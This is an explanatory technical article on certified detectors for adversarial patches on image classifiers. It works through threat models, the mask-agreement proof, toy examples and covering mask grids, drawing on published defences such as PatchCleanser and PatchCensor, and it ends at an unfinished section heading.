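# Certified Detection of Adversarial Patches by Masking Every Location and Checking That Predictions Agree

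## Adversarial patches and what a certified detector promises

An image classifier, nowadays almost always a neural network, assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "stop sign". An adversarial patch is a small region of the picture that an attacker fills with pixels chosen to make the classifier return a wrong label. Certified patch detectors defend against this attack by classifying many copies of the picture, each with a different region blanked out, and raising an alert when the labels disagree. For some pictures, the defender can prove before any attack that no patch up to a given size can produce a wrong label without setting off the alert.

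### Why a sticker is enough

Earlier attacks on classifiers mostly changed every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Such changes are easy to make in an image file but hard to make on an object in front of a camera. Huang, Ma and Li (2023) explain why in *PatchCensor*: physical noise destroys faint changes, sensors miss them, printers reproduce them badly, and an attacker can seldom repaint the whole background.

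In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that an attack be hard to see. They trained one patch by pasting it into random photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusting its pixels to raise the probability of a target label, here "toaster". Because the training averaged over scenes, the finished patch did not depend on any one of them. They printed it on an ordinary colour printer and tested it on VGG16, a standard image network. VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. With the patch lying on the table, it chose "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted into photographs as a control, was far less effective than the patch. They believe, but did not test, that the patch works because a classifier has to name the single most salient thing in the frame, and the patch is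 more salient than any real object.

The attacker therefore needs no knowledge of the scene and can post the patch online for others to print. People may well notice the patch, but many systems run without anyone checking each input, and a passer-by might mistake the sticker for art. On a third-party phone app, however, the patch worked only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

Attacks on road signs are the standard concern. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports that one attack, Robust Physical Perturbations, has high success rates against road-sign classifiers under varied real-world conditions. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) points out that stickers are already common on signs and are not removed quickly.

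A patch tailored to one picture can be quite small. McCoyd and colleagues attacked their own undefended classifier of handwritten digits, trying every position for the patch and aiming each time at one of the labels the classifier rated least likely. On the 28 by 28 pictures, a 4 by 4 patch succeeded 19% of the time, a 6 by 6 patch 45% and an 8 by 8 patch 80%. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, by Levine and Feizi, cites an attack on large colour photographs that reduced accuracy to zero with a patch covering 2% of the picture.

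### The threat model

Write x for the clean picture, y for its true label and f for the classifier. Let P be a grid the size of the picture, with 1 at every pixel inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and let x″ be any picture at all. The attacked picture is

x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ x″

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the original survives untouched. Inside it, the attacker's pixels replace the original completely, with no limit on how far they differ. P may be a square at any position, including on top of the object that matters. Call the set of all pictures the attacker can reach in this way A(x).

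An attacker defeats an undefended classifier by finding some x′ in A(x) with f(x′) ≠ y. If there is a detector, x′ must also raise no alert. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker's goal by these two conditions. The literature also assumes the attacker knows the network's weights and every detail of the defence, including its masks and thresholds. Few real attackers would know all this, but a proof that holds against this attacker also holds against those who know less.

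The defender fixes the patch bound, the largest patch the guarantee covers, in advance. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, describe it as a conservative estimate, and the guarantee does not apply if the actual patch exceeds it. When the bound is a square, smaller and oddly shaped patches that fit inside it are also covered, because an attacker who controls the square may leave some of its pixels unchanged. A leaf on a sign or a blurred spot on the lens is covered too, if it fits. The basic model excludes two stickers in opposite corners and a long thin strip, even one with fewer pixels than the square. The bound is measured in pixels in the frame, not centimetres on the sign, so a sticker that fills 2% of the frame at twenty metres fills about 8% at ten.

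### Two broken defences and the first proof

Early defences looked for signs of tampering and tried to clean them up. Digital watermarking, which Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018, computes how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's output and masks out unusually dense clusters of influential pixels. Local gradient smoothing, which Muzammal Naseer and co-authors proposed in 2019, damps the image wherever neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to inside a patch.

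In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) first attacked local gradient smoothing and digital watermarking without accounting for their clean-up steps, and roughly reproduced the good published results. On ImageNet photographs with a 42 by 42 patch, smoothing kept 78% of predictions correct and watermarking 56%. They then built the clean-up steps into the attack. For smoothing, they optimised the patch directly through the clean-up step. Watermarking's masking step has no usable gradient, so they computed gradients as if that step left the image unchanged. Accuracy fell to 14% for smoothing and 13% for watermarking, and with a 60 by 60 patch to 3% and 5%, even though the attacker could place the patch only in the corners of the picture.

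The same problem affects any defence tested only by attacking it. Running attacks gives an upper limit on the defence's accuracy under attack, which a better attack can lower. Testing every possible patch is infeasible, because a 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 colour picture has 784 possible positions and, at 256 levels per colour channel, about 10^180 possible contents at each position. A proof gives a lower limit on accuracy that holds against every attack within the threat model.

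Chiang and colleagues obtained theirs by interval bound propagation, a technique from earlier work on faint whole-image changes. Fix one patch position. Each pixel inside the patch could take any value from 0 to 1, so give it that whole interval; each pixel outside gets an interval of zero width. Then push the intervals through the network layer by layer. For a layer that multiplies by weights W and adds b, an interval with centre c and half-width r becomes one with

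centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r

and for a step such as ReLU, which never decreases as its input grows, it is enough to apply the step to both ends. At the last layer, compare the lowest possible score for the true label with the highest possible score for every other label. If the true label is still ahead, no patch content at that position can change the answer. The certificate requires this at every position.

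The intervals are loose because the calculation lets every unit take its worst value at once, which no single patch could cause. A failed check therefore does not show that an attack exists. To get useful certificates, the network has to learn weights that keep the intervals narrow, which lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, the best model labelled 47.8% of clean pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of pictures whose label was both correct and provably safe from any 5 by 5 patch, was 30.3%. Checking every position during training would have taken almost 15 days for this network, so training sampled only a few positions per picture. The paper describes the method as "unlikely to scale to ImageNet". A classifier that is wrong more than half the time is too inaccurate for driving, but after this paper a patch defence without a proof was much harder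 to justify.

### Alert or correct

Interval bounds prove that the label stays correct despite the patch, a guarantee known as certified recovery. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that, on every patched version of the picture, the system either returns the correct label or raises an alert.

Zhou and colleagues give the formal version. A detector consists of the classifier f, an alert function w and a certification function v. It certifies a clean picture x if, for every x′ in A(x),

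f(x′) ≠ y implies w(x′) = True.

Certified detectors usually establish this guarantee by masking different regions in copies of the image, so that at least one copy hides the whole patch. If every masked copy of the clean image gets the true label, the copy that hides the patch still gets it after the attack, and so disagrees with any wrong prediction on the attacked image.

Certification needs the true label, so it happens before deployment, on a labelled test set. At run time the detector receives a picture that may or may not contain a patch, and it has no access to the clean original or to whether that original was certifiable. A certified accuracy of 60% is therefore an estimate that 60% of pictures like the test pictures are safe in this sense. The absence of an alert on a particular picture does not prove that its predicted label is right. A detector that alerts on every input satisfies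 the definition for every picture, so the guarantee means little unless we also know how often the detector alerts on clean pictures.

Researchers define certified detection differently. Some detectors, including PatchCensor, guarantee an alert only when the patch *changes* the label. The two definitions are equivalent when the classifier labels the clean picture correctly, but they differ when it does not. Zhou and colleagues imagine a cliff warning sign that the classifier mistakes for a no-limit sign, and on which the detector alerts. An attacker could use a patch to silence the alert while keeping the wrong label. The change-based guarantee does not cover this attack because the label stays the same.

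A drawback of detection is that an attacker can force alerts at will. Xiang and colleagues object that a patch can make McCoyd and colleagues' scheme abstain every time, which is a serious fault in a fully driverless car, with no human to take over. Detection makes sense where there is a useful way to respond to an alert. Huang and colleagues describe a driving assistant that hands control to the driver or takes a cautious action. Zhou and colleagues suggest a checkpoint, where staff give less scrutiny to people the system recognises without an alert. A person with a sticker on their face could delay the queue, but should not be able to pass as somebody else without triggering an alert.

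In return for a weaker guarantee, the defender can use nearly the whole picture. Levine and Feizi's recovery scheme gives the stronger guarantee, but its network classifies one narrow column of the picture at a time and the columns vote. On a picture 32 pixels wide with columns 4 pixels wide, a 5-pixel patch touches 8 of the 32 columns. It might move all 8 votes from the right label to a single wrong one, so the right label needs a lead of about 16 votes. The scheme raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30.3% to 57.6% but reached only 13.9% on ImageNet. A 4-pixel column of a photograph often does not contain enough information to tell a dog from a cat.

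Huang and colleagues tested this weakness by shrinking CIFAR-10 pictures and padding them back to full size. With the picture at 20 by 20 pixels, the column-voting scheme's certified accuracy fell from 51.9% to 1.0%, while their detector's fell from 88.9% to 66.6%. The comparison somewhat favors detection, because the detector used a much stronger pretrained network, and it applies only to recovery schemes that work from fragments. PatchCleanser instead recovers the label by masking twice, and it reaches 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch. No method can recover a label when the patch hides the only thing in the picture that determines it. A detector cannot certify such a picture either, but it can still raise an alert.

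### The test pictures and the 2% patch

Most results in this field come from five public datasets. Huang and colleagues give the counts and sizes below for CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet.

| Dataset | Contents | Images | Size in pixels | Usual patch bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 70,000 | 28 × 28 | 5 × 5 (3.2% of the picture) |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 60,000 | 32 × 32 | 5 × 5 (2.4%) |
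| CIFAR-100 | everyday objects and animals, 100 classes | 60,000 | 32 × 32 | about 2% |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, 43 classes | 51,839 | 48 × 48 | about 2% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 1,431,167 | 469 × 387 on average | 32 × 32 after scaling to 224 × 224 (2%) |

A 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 picture is one seventh of the picture's width and height, the size of a 3-centimetre sticker on a photograph printed 21 centimetres square. Set-ups also differ in ways that the percentages don't show. Levine and Feizi's ImageNet patch is 42 by 42, which is 2% of the area only because their pictures are 299 pixels wide; at 224 it would be 3.5%. Zhou and colleagues use a 32-pixel patch even on CIFAR-100, so they presumably enlarge the pictures first, since the patch would otherwise cover the whole picture.

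These sizes are conventions more than estimates of what an attacker would do. McCoyd and colleagues chose 5 by 5 for all their datasets because Chiang and colleagues had used it. A patch covering 2% of the picture is a demanding test when the attacker tailors it to one picture, but it may be too small to represent a sticker that a stranger could download and print. Brown and colleagues found that a patch must be considerably larger to work on any scene and on a network the attacker has never had access to. Huang and colleagues do test bounds up to 25% of the picture, a square 112 pixels wide at ImageNet scale.

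## The agreement rule and its proof

The simplest certified detector consists of an ordinary classifier and a covering mask set, a list of masks chosen so that every patch within the bound lies wholly inside at least one of them. Under the strict agreement rule, the detector classifies the picture once unmasked and once under each mask, and raises an alert unless all the labels match. McCoyd and colleagues proposed a looser form of this rule in 2020, and Zhou and colleagues find some version of it in every earlier certified detector they know of except one of their own.

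### Two procedures

The detector uses the masked copies at run time, and a tester uses them beforehand to issue certificates. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) presents these procedures as separate algorithms, with a confidence threshold that the strict rule omits.

At run time the detector receives a picture x̂, which may or may not contain a patch:

1. Classify x̂ and keep the label f(x̂).
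2. For each mask M in the set, blank out the region M and classify the masked copy x̂_M.
3. If any f(x̂_M) differs from f(x̂), raise an alert. Otherwise output f(x̂) in silence.

At certification the tester has a clean picture x and its true label y:

1. For each mask M in the set, classify the masked copy x_M.
2. If every f(x_M) equals y, certify x. Otherwise do not.

The run-time procedure compares the masked predictions with the label predicted for the full picture because the true label is unavailable. Neither procedure searches for a patch or simulates an attack.

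### The proof

A mask M, like the patch P, is a grid with 1 at every pixel it hides and 0 elsewhere. The masked copy of x is x_M = (1 − M) ⊙ x. The mask covers the patch when every patch pixel is also masked, that is, when P ⊙ M = P. A(x) is again the set of all pictures the attacker can make from x.

The claim is that if f(x_M) = y for every mask M in the set, then every x′ in A(x) with f(x′) ≠ y raises an alert.

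1. Take any x′ in A(x), and let P be the region the attacker used. The mask set is covering, so it contains a mask M with P ⊙ M = P.
2. The attacked picture is x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ x″, so its masked copy is x′_M = (1 − M) ⊙ (1 − P) ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ P ⊙ x″.
3. In the term with x″, (1 − M) ⊙ P = P − P ⊙ M = P − P = 0. The attacker's pixels drop out.
4. In the term with x, (1 − M) ⊙ (1 − P) = 1 − M − P + P ⊙ M = 1 − M. This leaves (1 − M) ⊙ x, so x′_M = x_M.
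5. The classifier receives the same input in both cases and returns the same label, so f(x′_M) = f(x_M) = y.
6. If f(x′) ≠ y, then f(x′_M) ≠ f(x′), and the run-time procedure raises an alert.

The proof works for any network and any patch content. It requires a deterministic classifier and a mask fill that does not depend on the pixels underneath, or step 4 fails. The attacker may fully control every other masked prediction. McCoyd and colleagues make this worst-case assumption explicitly, because a mask that hides only part of the patch leaves the attacker some pixels to use.

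Without certification, we would know only that one masked copy is free of the attacker's pixels. Xiang and colleagues describe the prediction on such a copy as "likely to be correct". Certification checks that the prediction on the clean picture is correct under every mask, because nobody knows in advance which mask will cover the attacker's patch.

The proof does not use f(x), the label the classifier gives the full clean picture. A picture that the classifier mislabels could therefore still be certified if the classifier labels every masked copy correctly. Zhou and colleagues found only one such picture among the 8,751 ImageNet pictures that their classifier mislabelled.

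Step 5 also uses only the mask that covers the patch, so a single correct masked prediction protects every patch position that mask covers, even if other masked predictions are wrong. Zhou and colleagues state this as a separate theorem.

### A strip of six pixels

A one-dimensional picture with six pixels, numbered 0 to 5, is small enough to check by hand. Each pixel holds a whole number from −9 (deep blue) to 9 (deep red). The classifier adds up the pixels, counting masked ones as 0, and outputs "red" if the total is above zero and "blue" otherwise. The patch is 2 pixels wide, so it can start at any pixel from 0 to 4.

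The masks are 3 pixels wide and start at pixels 0, 2 and 3. The mask on pixels 0–2 covers a patch that starts at 0 or 1, the mask on pixels 2–4 covers one that starts at 2 or 3, and the mask on pixels 3–5 covers one that starts at 3 or 4. So wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it.

The table gives the classifier's totals for two strips whose true label is red. In both, the attacker writes −9 into pixels 2 and 3.

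| Classifier's input | Even strip, clean (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | Even strip, patched (2, 2, −9, −9, 2, 2) | Uneven strip, clean (−1, −1, 5, 3, 3, −1) | Uneven strip, patched (−1, −1, −9, −9, 3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strip | 12, red | −10, blue | 8, red | −18, blue |
| Pixels 0–2 masked | 6, red | −5, blue | 5, red | −7, blue |
| Pixels 2–4 masked | 6, red | 6, red | −3, blue | −3, blue |
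| Pixels 3–5 masked | 6, red | −5, blue | 3, red | −11, blue |
| Result | silent, certified | alert | alert, not certified | silent and wrong |

Every masked prediction on the clean even strip is correct, so the strip is certified. The patch changes the predictions for the full strip and two of the masked copies to "blue". The copy with pixels 2–4 masked still adds up to 6, as it did before the attack, so its prediction stays "red" and disagrees with the full strip's. With 19 possible values per pixel, there are 1,805 combinations of patch position and content, and three masked classifications of the clean strip are enough to certify it against all of them.

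The uneven strip has a red object on pixels 2–4 and a faintly blue background. When the mask hides the object, the classifier outputs "blue" even without an attack. The attacker puts the patch on pixels 2 and 3, which changes the output to "blue" for the full strip. The output also changes to "blue" for the copies with pixels 0–2 and pixels 3–5 masked, because each still contains one pixel of the patch. The copy with pixels 2–4 masked was already labeled "blue". All four labels now agree on the wrong answer, so the detector misses the attack.

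The same detector would have raised an alert on the clean uneven strip, because the label for one masked copy differs from the label for the full strip. With the patch added, the detector outputs the wrong label and raises no alert.

The attacker has to choose the patch's position well. If the patch sits on pixels 3 and 4, the mask on pixels 3–5 also covers it, and that masked copy still sums to 3 and stays red. The uneven strip is open to silent attack at one of the five patch positions, which is enough for the attacker.

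Zhou and colleagues show the same failure on a real traffic sign. Their classifier correctly classifies a 50 km/h sign from GTSRB and many of its masked copies, but classifies the remaining copies as 100 km/h. They present a patched version of the sign that the classifier gets wrong and on which all masked predictions agree.

### Sound but incomplete

The certificate is sound, meaning that the guarantee holds whenever the check passes. It is also incomplete, because some pictures fail the check even though no patch could defeat the detector on them.

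If the uneven strip is instead −1, −1, 5, 3, 9, 1, the copy with pixels 2–4 masked adds up to −1 and is classified as blue, so the strip gets no certificate. Only this mask fully covers a patch on pixels 2–3. With the patch there, the copy with pixels 0–2 masked contains one patch pixel plus 9 and 1. No pixel can go below −9, so the total is at least 1 and the copy stays red whatever the attacker does. If the full strip turns blue, its prediction disagrees with that copy's and the detector raises an alert. The strip is therefore safe, but the check doesn't certify it because it treats any wrong masked prediction as a possible opening for an attack.

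How often an uncertified image is actually vulnerable depends on the kind of image. McCoyd and colleagues suspected that many of the images they could not certify were still secure. Zhou and colleagues later attacked uncertified images and broke nearly all of those from ImageNet, but they report success on only "more than a quarter" of uncertified traffic signs. For hard photographs like ImageNet's, a missing certificate therefore usually indicates a real weakness.

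Changing the rule for which labels must agree would not fix the silent failures. On the patched uneven strip, every masked prediction matches the full one, as it does on any clean picture that passes without an alert. A rule based only on matches and mismatches cannot distinguish these inputs, so to catch the patched strip it would have to raise an alert on every input. Zhou and colleagues make this argument to justify using the classifier's confidence as well as its labels.

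### Wrong labels or changed labels

An appendix to the December 2025 report by Zhou and colleagues sorts published schemes by which of the two definitions of certified detection they follow. PatchGuard++, ScaleCert (a 2021 detector) and the scheme by McCoyd and colleagues are meant to raise an alert for every wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y. PatchCensor, ViP (a transformer-based detector from 2022) and CrossCert are meant to raise an alert for every label that differs from the clean prediction, f(x′) ≠ f(x). The 2025 report criticises this change-based definition, which the same group had adopted in *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024).

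To guarantee an alert on every wrong label, the tester needs f(x_M) = y for every mask M on the clean picture x. If the guarantee is instead for every changed label, it is enough that f(x_M) = f(x) for every mask, and the proof is the same with f(x) in place of y.

Suppose a red object in bad light produces the clean strip −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1. The toy classifier wrongly labels the full strip and all three masked copies blue. Under the change-based definition, this strip earns a certificate. The guarantee is real but perverse, because a patch that changed the label to the correct "red" would set off an alert, while the unpatched strip passes as "blue" without one.

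Under the wrong-label definition, the strip cannot be certified. The attacker may leave the patch pixels unchanged, so A(x) includes the clean picture, which here is mislabelled and raises no alert. Certifying any mislabelled picture under this definition requires an alert on the clean picture. The strict rule certifies such a picture only when every masked copy is labelled correctly, as in the single ImageNet case above.

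Huang and colleagues have a reasonable defence of the change-based view. If the classifier mislabels the copy that hides the patch, the attacker had no influence on that error, and a security guarantee can fairly cover only what the attacker does. Zhou and colleagues' example of a misread cliff sign counters this defence, because the attacker there is content with a mistake the classifier already makes. The wrong-label definition is more useful to whoever acts on the output, because a misread sign is dangerous whoever caused the misreading.

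The choice affects the share of pictures certified but not certified accuracy, which counts only pictures with a correct clean label, for which the two checks are the same. Without extra training, PatchCensor certifies 73.5% of ImageNet pictures against a 2% patch, but only 67.2% of all the pictures are both certified and correctly labelled. McCoyd and colleagues call a picture "certified safe" when the predictions rule out any undetected change of label, and "certified accurate" when the label is also correct. By that wording, "certified safe" concerns changes of label, although Zhou and colleagues place the scheme in the wrong-label group.

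Some papers also require the detector to raise no alert on the clean version of any picture it certifies, while others leave this open. For some pictures, CrossCert guarantees that every patched version gets the right label and raises no alert, so the attacker cannot force false alarms. Its paper calls this stronger guarantee unwavering certification, and it covers at most 44.68% of pictures on ImageNet.

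### What silence shows

Checking whether f(x_M) = f(x) requires no true label, so anyone can run the check on a live input, as PatchCensor does. Its function v returns 1 when all masked predictions equal the prediction on the full picture, and Huang and colleagues use v both to certify clean pictures and to judge new ones. They call an inference "verified" when v = 1 and add that "we can trust the prediction made by the model".

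The patched uneven strip contradicts this. Its four labels agree, v returns 1, and the label is the one the attacker chose. PatchCensor's proof is correct, but it assumes that the clean picture x passes the check, and concludes that any patched version that also passes must have the same label. At run time nobody knows whether the clean picture would have passed.

Huang and colleagues recognise this problem in their discussion, where they ask "What if the minority is wrong?" and give a real example, a photograph of a mud turtle. On the clean photograph, 69 predictions are for mud turtle and 53 for terrapin, a similar animal, so the check fails and the detector raises an alert. On a patched version, all 122 predictions are for terrapin, so the check passes. McCoyd and colleagues had expected unanimous wrong predictions on clean pictures to be rare, even within a small cluster of neighbouring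 masks. That expectation is less likely to hold on ImageNet, which has many near-identical classes.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the guarantee is statistical, applying to a distribution of images and not to a particular input. They put its strength at θ, the probability that a prediction is correct and robust, and set θ equal to the certified accuracy on clean test data. This is right. They also suggest that θ indicates how far to trust the model when an input passes the check, but this does not follow.

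Suppose a detector has a certified accuracy of 67.2% on 1,000 pictures like those in ImageNet. With no attack, it raises no alert on about 735 of them and labels about 91% of those correctly, so roughly one in twelve predictions made without an alert is wrong. If an attacker patches all 1,000 pictures, the detector still either outputs the right label or raises an alert on 672 of them, but it may mislabel all of the other 328 without raising an alert. If the attacker also uses the patches to force alerts on the 672, every remaining prediction made without an alert is wrong.

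Certified accuracy therefore limits the share of *all* inputs that can be wrong and silent, here to 32.8%, but not the share of *silent* inputs that are wrong. An attacker who can choose which pictures to patch will prefer the ones the detector cannot certify. Every patched picture may then be wrong and silent, although such pictures still make up at most 32.8% of all inputs.

A patch within the bound can change a picture's label without raising an alert only if the detector would raise an alert on the clean picture. To see why, let x be the clean picture, x̂ the patched picture, and M the mask that covers the patch. The masked copies x_M and x̂_M are identical, so f(x_M) = f(x̂_M). If the detector raises no alert on x̂, then f(x̂_M) = f(x̂), and so f(x_M) = f(x̂). If the patch changed the label, then f(x) differs from f(x̂) and therefore from f(x_M), so the detector would raise an alert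 on x. The mud turtle and the uneven strip are both examples of this.

Certified recovery can offer more at run time. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a certificate that Maksym Yatsura and co-authors proposed in 2023, which relies on patching being reversible. If x̂ is a patched version of x, then x is also a patched version of x̂, because a patch could restore the original pixels. So if the recovery scheme can prove that no further patch changes its label for x̂, that label must equal its label for x.

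Existing masking-based recovery schemes cannot issue this certificate when it is most needed. They certify a picture when the predictions on all its masked copies match the prediction on the full picture. If an attack changes the label of a certified picture, the attacked version still shares a masked copy with the clean one. That copy gets the original label, which differs from the attacked picture's new label, so the check always fails.

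Zhou and colleagues instead propose MRCert, which applies separate conditions to inputs that look clean and inputs that look patched, with up to four masks on the picture at once. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy on attacked pictures is 35.1% against a patch 16 pixels wide, which has a quarter of the area of the usual 32-pixel patch. The certificate applies only if the input is clean or differs from a clean picture by one patch within the bound. Even then, it guarantees only that the label matches the clean prediction, which may be wrong.

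## Choosing masks that cover every patch position

The proof for the strict agreement rule holds for any set of masks that covers every patch position, so the defender can choose the set. Wider masks hide more of the picture, which makes a wrong masked prediction more likely. Covering every position takes more masks if they are narrow, and the classifier has to run once for each mask. Xiang and colleagues count about 40,000 possible positions for a 24-pixel mask on a 224-pixel picture, too many to try on every input. Published schemes therefore place identical masks on a regular grid, with the width and spacing set to cover every patch position.

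### The covering condition

Take a single row of n pixels, numbered 0 to n − 1, and a patch p pixels wide. The patch can start at any pixel from 0 to n − p, which makes n − p + 1 positions. A mask of width m that starts at pixel i hides pixels i to i + m − 1. It covers a patch that starts at pixel a if the patch begins no earlier than the mask and ends no later:

i ≤ a and a + p − 1 ≤ i + m − 1

The second inequality rearranges to a ≤ i + m − p. One mask therefore covers every patch that starts between i and i + m − p, which is m − p + 1 consecutive positions. A mask as wide as the patch covers only one patch position.

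Now place masks s pixels apart, a distance called the stride. The mask at i covers patches that start as late as i + m − p, and its neighbour covers patches that start at i + s or later. No position falls between them as long as i + s is at most i + m − p + 1, which gives

m ≥ p + s − 1

Xiang and colleagues prove this condition as a lemma. The mask needs p pixels to hide the patch, plus s − 1 more because the patch may begin anywhere between one mask's start and the next. This is why the six-pixel strip used earlier, with its 2-pixel patch and a stride of 2, needed masks 3 pixels wide. With a stride of 1, the masks could be 2 pixels wide, but the strip would need five of them instead of three.

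The same reasoning works in two dimensions. A rectangular mask covers a rectangular patch when it covers the patch both horizontally and vertically, so the defender works out the starting positions for each axis separately and places a mask at every combination of the two. The same condition applies to masks that slide over a network's features or a transformer's tokens, with sizes and positions measured in features or tokens instead of pixels.

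### PatchCleanser's grid with a fixed budget

Xiang and colleagues begin with the number of masks the defender can afford. For a budget of k masks per axis, they set

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The masks start at 0, s, 2s and so on for as long as they fit, and one more starts at n − m, flush with the far edge. This comes to ⌈(n − m) / s⌉ + 1 masks per axis, which never exceeds k.

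In the usual ImageNet test, the image is 224 pixels wide, the patch is 32 pixels wide and the budget is 6 masks per axis. There are 193 patch positions along each axis, so the stride is 193 / 6 rounded up, which is 33, and the mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The first five masks start at 0, 33, 66, 99 and 132. The sixth starts at 160 because a mask starting at 165 would run past the edge.

| Mask starts at pixel | Pixels hidden | Covers patches that start at |
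|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–63 | 0–32 |
| 33 | 33–96 | 33–65 |
| 66 | 66–129 | 66–98 |
| 99 | 99–162 | 99–131 |
| 132 | 132–195 | 132–164 |
| 160 | 160–223 | 160–192 |

The last column includes every position from 0 to 192, and the final two masks overlap on five positions. Six starts on each axis give 36 masks, which together cover all 193 × 193 = 37,249 patch positions. Zhou and colleagues use the same construction, also with 36 masks, in their main experiments.

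The masks can't be any narrower at this stride. If they were 63 pixels wide, no mask would fully cover a patch starting at pixel 32, 65, 98 or 131. Across both axes, that leaves 1,528 positions uncovered, about 4% of the total, and an attacker who knows the masks would use one of them. PatchCleanser's certification procedure first checks that the masks cover every position, and certifies no picture if the check fails. A defender can run this check by brute force because it involves only positions, not the classifier.

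No arrangement of 64-pixel masks can cover every patch position with fewer than 36 masks, because the 36 patches whose row and column starts are both in the list 0, 33, 66, 99, 132, 165 each need a separate mask. Any two of these patches start at least 33 pixels apart on some axis, but two patches under the same mask can start at most 32 pixels apart on either axis. The same argument works for any square grid built this way, so PatchCleanser's construction always uses the fewest masks possible for a given mask width.

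### What wider masks cost

A 64-pixel mask hides 8.2% of the picture in order to cover a patch that fills 2.0%. The only way to narrow the masks without leaving gaps is to use more of them. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel picture, the formulas give:

| Masks per axis | Masks in total | Stride | Mask width | Share of the picture one mask hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 97 | 128 | 32.7% |
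| 3 | 9 | 65 | 96 | 18.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 49 | 80 | 12.8% |
| 6 | 36 | 33 | 64 | 8.2% |
| 12 | 144 | 17 | 48 | 4.6% |
| 193 | 37,249 | 1 | 32 | 2.0% |

Going from 4 masks to 36 cuts the hidden share by three quarters. Going from 36 to 144 doesn't quite halve it.

With only four masks, there are only four chances for a disagreement under the strict rule. But each mask hides a third of the picture, which in many photographs is enough to hide the object and prevent certification.

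Xiang and colleagues tested a vision transformer on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, using from 4 to 36 masks. Certified accuracy rose from 44.3% at the fastest setting to 62.2% at the most accurate, steeply at first and then levelling off. Clean accuracy stayed between 82.7% and 83.8%. PatchCleanser certifies recovery, which requires correct predictions with two masks on the picture at once, so a detector with the same masks should lose less certified accuracy than PatchCleanser does as the masks widen.

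*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a recovery scheme that uses a single round of masking. On a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, widening the masks from 56 to 120 pixels lowered its certified accuracy on ImageNet from 68.5% to 54.3%, even though it needed fewer of the wider masks and so fewer predictions had to be right.

With a fixed number of masks, increasing the maximum patch size has a modest effect on mask width and certified accuracy. For a 16-pixel patch, 36 masks must each be 50 pixels wide, or 5.0% of the picture, and most of the area each one hides is there to make up for the stride. Doubling the patch's width to 32 pixels quadruples its area but widens the masks only to 64 pixels. When Zhou and colleagues made this change, the strict rule's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.7% to 69.3%.

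Narrower masks only partly fix some certification failures. Zhou and colleagues examined the pictures that their detector, HiCert, could not certify even at a very lenient setting. HiCert also uses the classifier's confidence, which lets it accept some disagreements between predictions. Most of the failures were of two kinds. Some pictures contained objects of two different classes, and when a mask covered one object, the classifier named the other. Others had a single object that looked like something else when a mask covered part of it.

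### Nine masks for every patch

The proof requires only one mask to cover each possible patch position, but McCoyd and colleagues chose masks so that nine do. Their detector arranges the masked predictions in a grid that matches the mask positions, then looks for 3 by 3 blocks of predictions with the same label. It raises an alert if two blocks have different labels. An isolated wrong prediction on a clean picture cannot fill a block, so it does not cause a false alert. On an attacked picture, the nine copies that hide the patch should form a block with the true label.

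If each mask is two pixels wider than the patch and moves one pixel at a time, nine masks can cover the same patch. For a 5 by 5 patch on a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit, the 7 by 7 mask fits in 22 positions per axis, so the classifier makes 484 predictions per image. The strict rule needs only one covering mask, so it can move the same mask three pixels at a time, which takes 8 positions per axis, or 64 predictions. The extra coverage therefore requires more than seven times as many predictions.

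The covering condition extends easily to this case. A patch that starts at pixel a lies under every mask that starts between a − (m − p) and a, a run of m − p + 1 pixels. If the run is at least c strides long, it always contains at least c mask starts. So for every patch to lie under c masks per axis,

m ≥ p + cs − 1

With c = 1 this is the condition derived above, and with c = 3 and a stride of 1 it gives McCoyd and colleagues' p + 2. For higher-resolution pictures they propose larger strides and a mask width of p + 3s, which is one pixel more than necessary. For example, they use a 16-pixel mask for a 10-pixel patch with a stride of 2, although 15 pixels would be enough. On a 224-pixel picture with a 32-pixel patch, 64-pixel masks would need a stride of 11 to provide threefold coverage on each axis, which takes 256 masks instead of 36.

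Patches near the edges of the picture get less of this extra coverage. In the 22 by 22 grid as McCoyd and colleagues describe it, only one mask covers a patch in the top left corner. A patch has nine covering masks only if it lies at least two pixels from every edge, which is true of 400 of its 576 possible positions. Their security argument assumes that the attacker can never affect a whole 3 by 3 block of predictions, so it doesn't apply to the other 176 positions. Letting the masks hang over the edge by two pixels on every side would fix this and raise the number of predictions to 676. The strict rule doesn't have this problem, because its proof requires only one covering mask, and even a corner patch has one.

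Nine covering masks do not seem necessary in practice either. Xiang and colleagues ran McCoyd and colleagues' detector with PatchCleanser's mask set, and it reached up to 74.3% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch.

### Rectangles and irregular shapes

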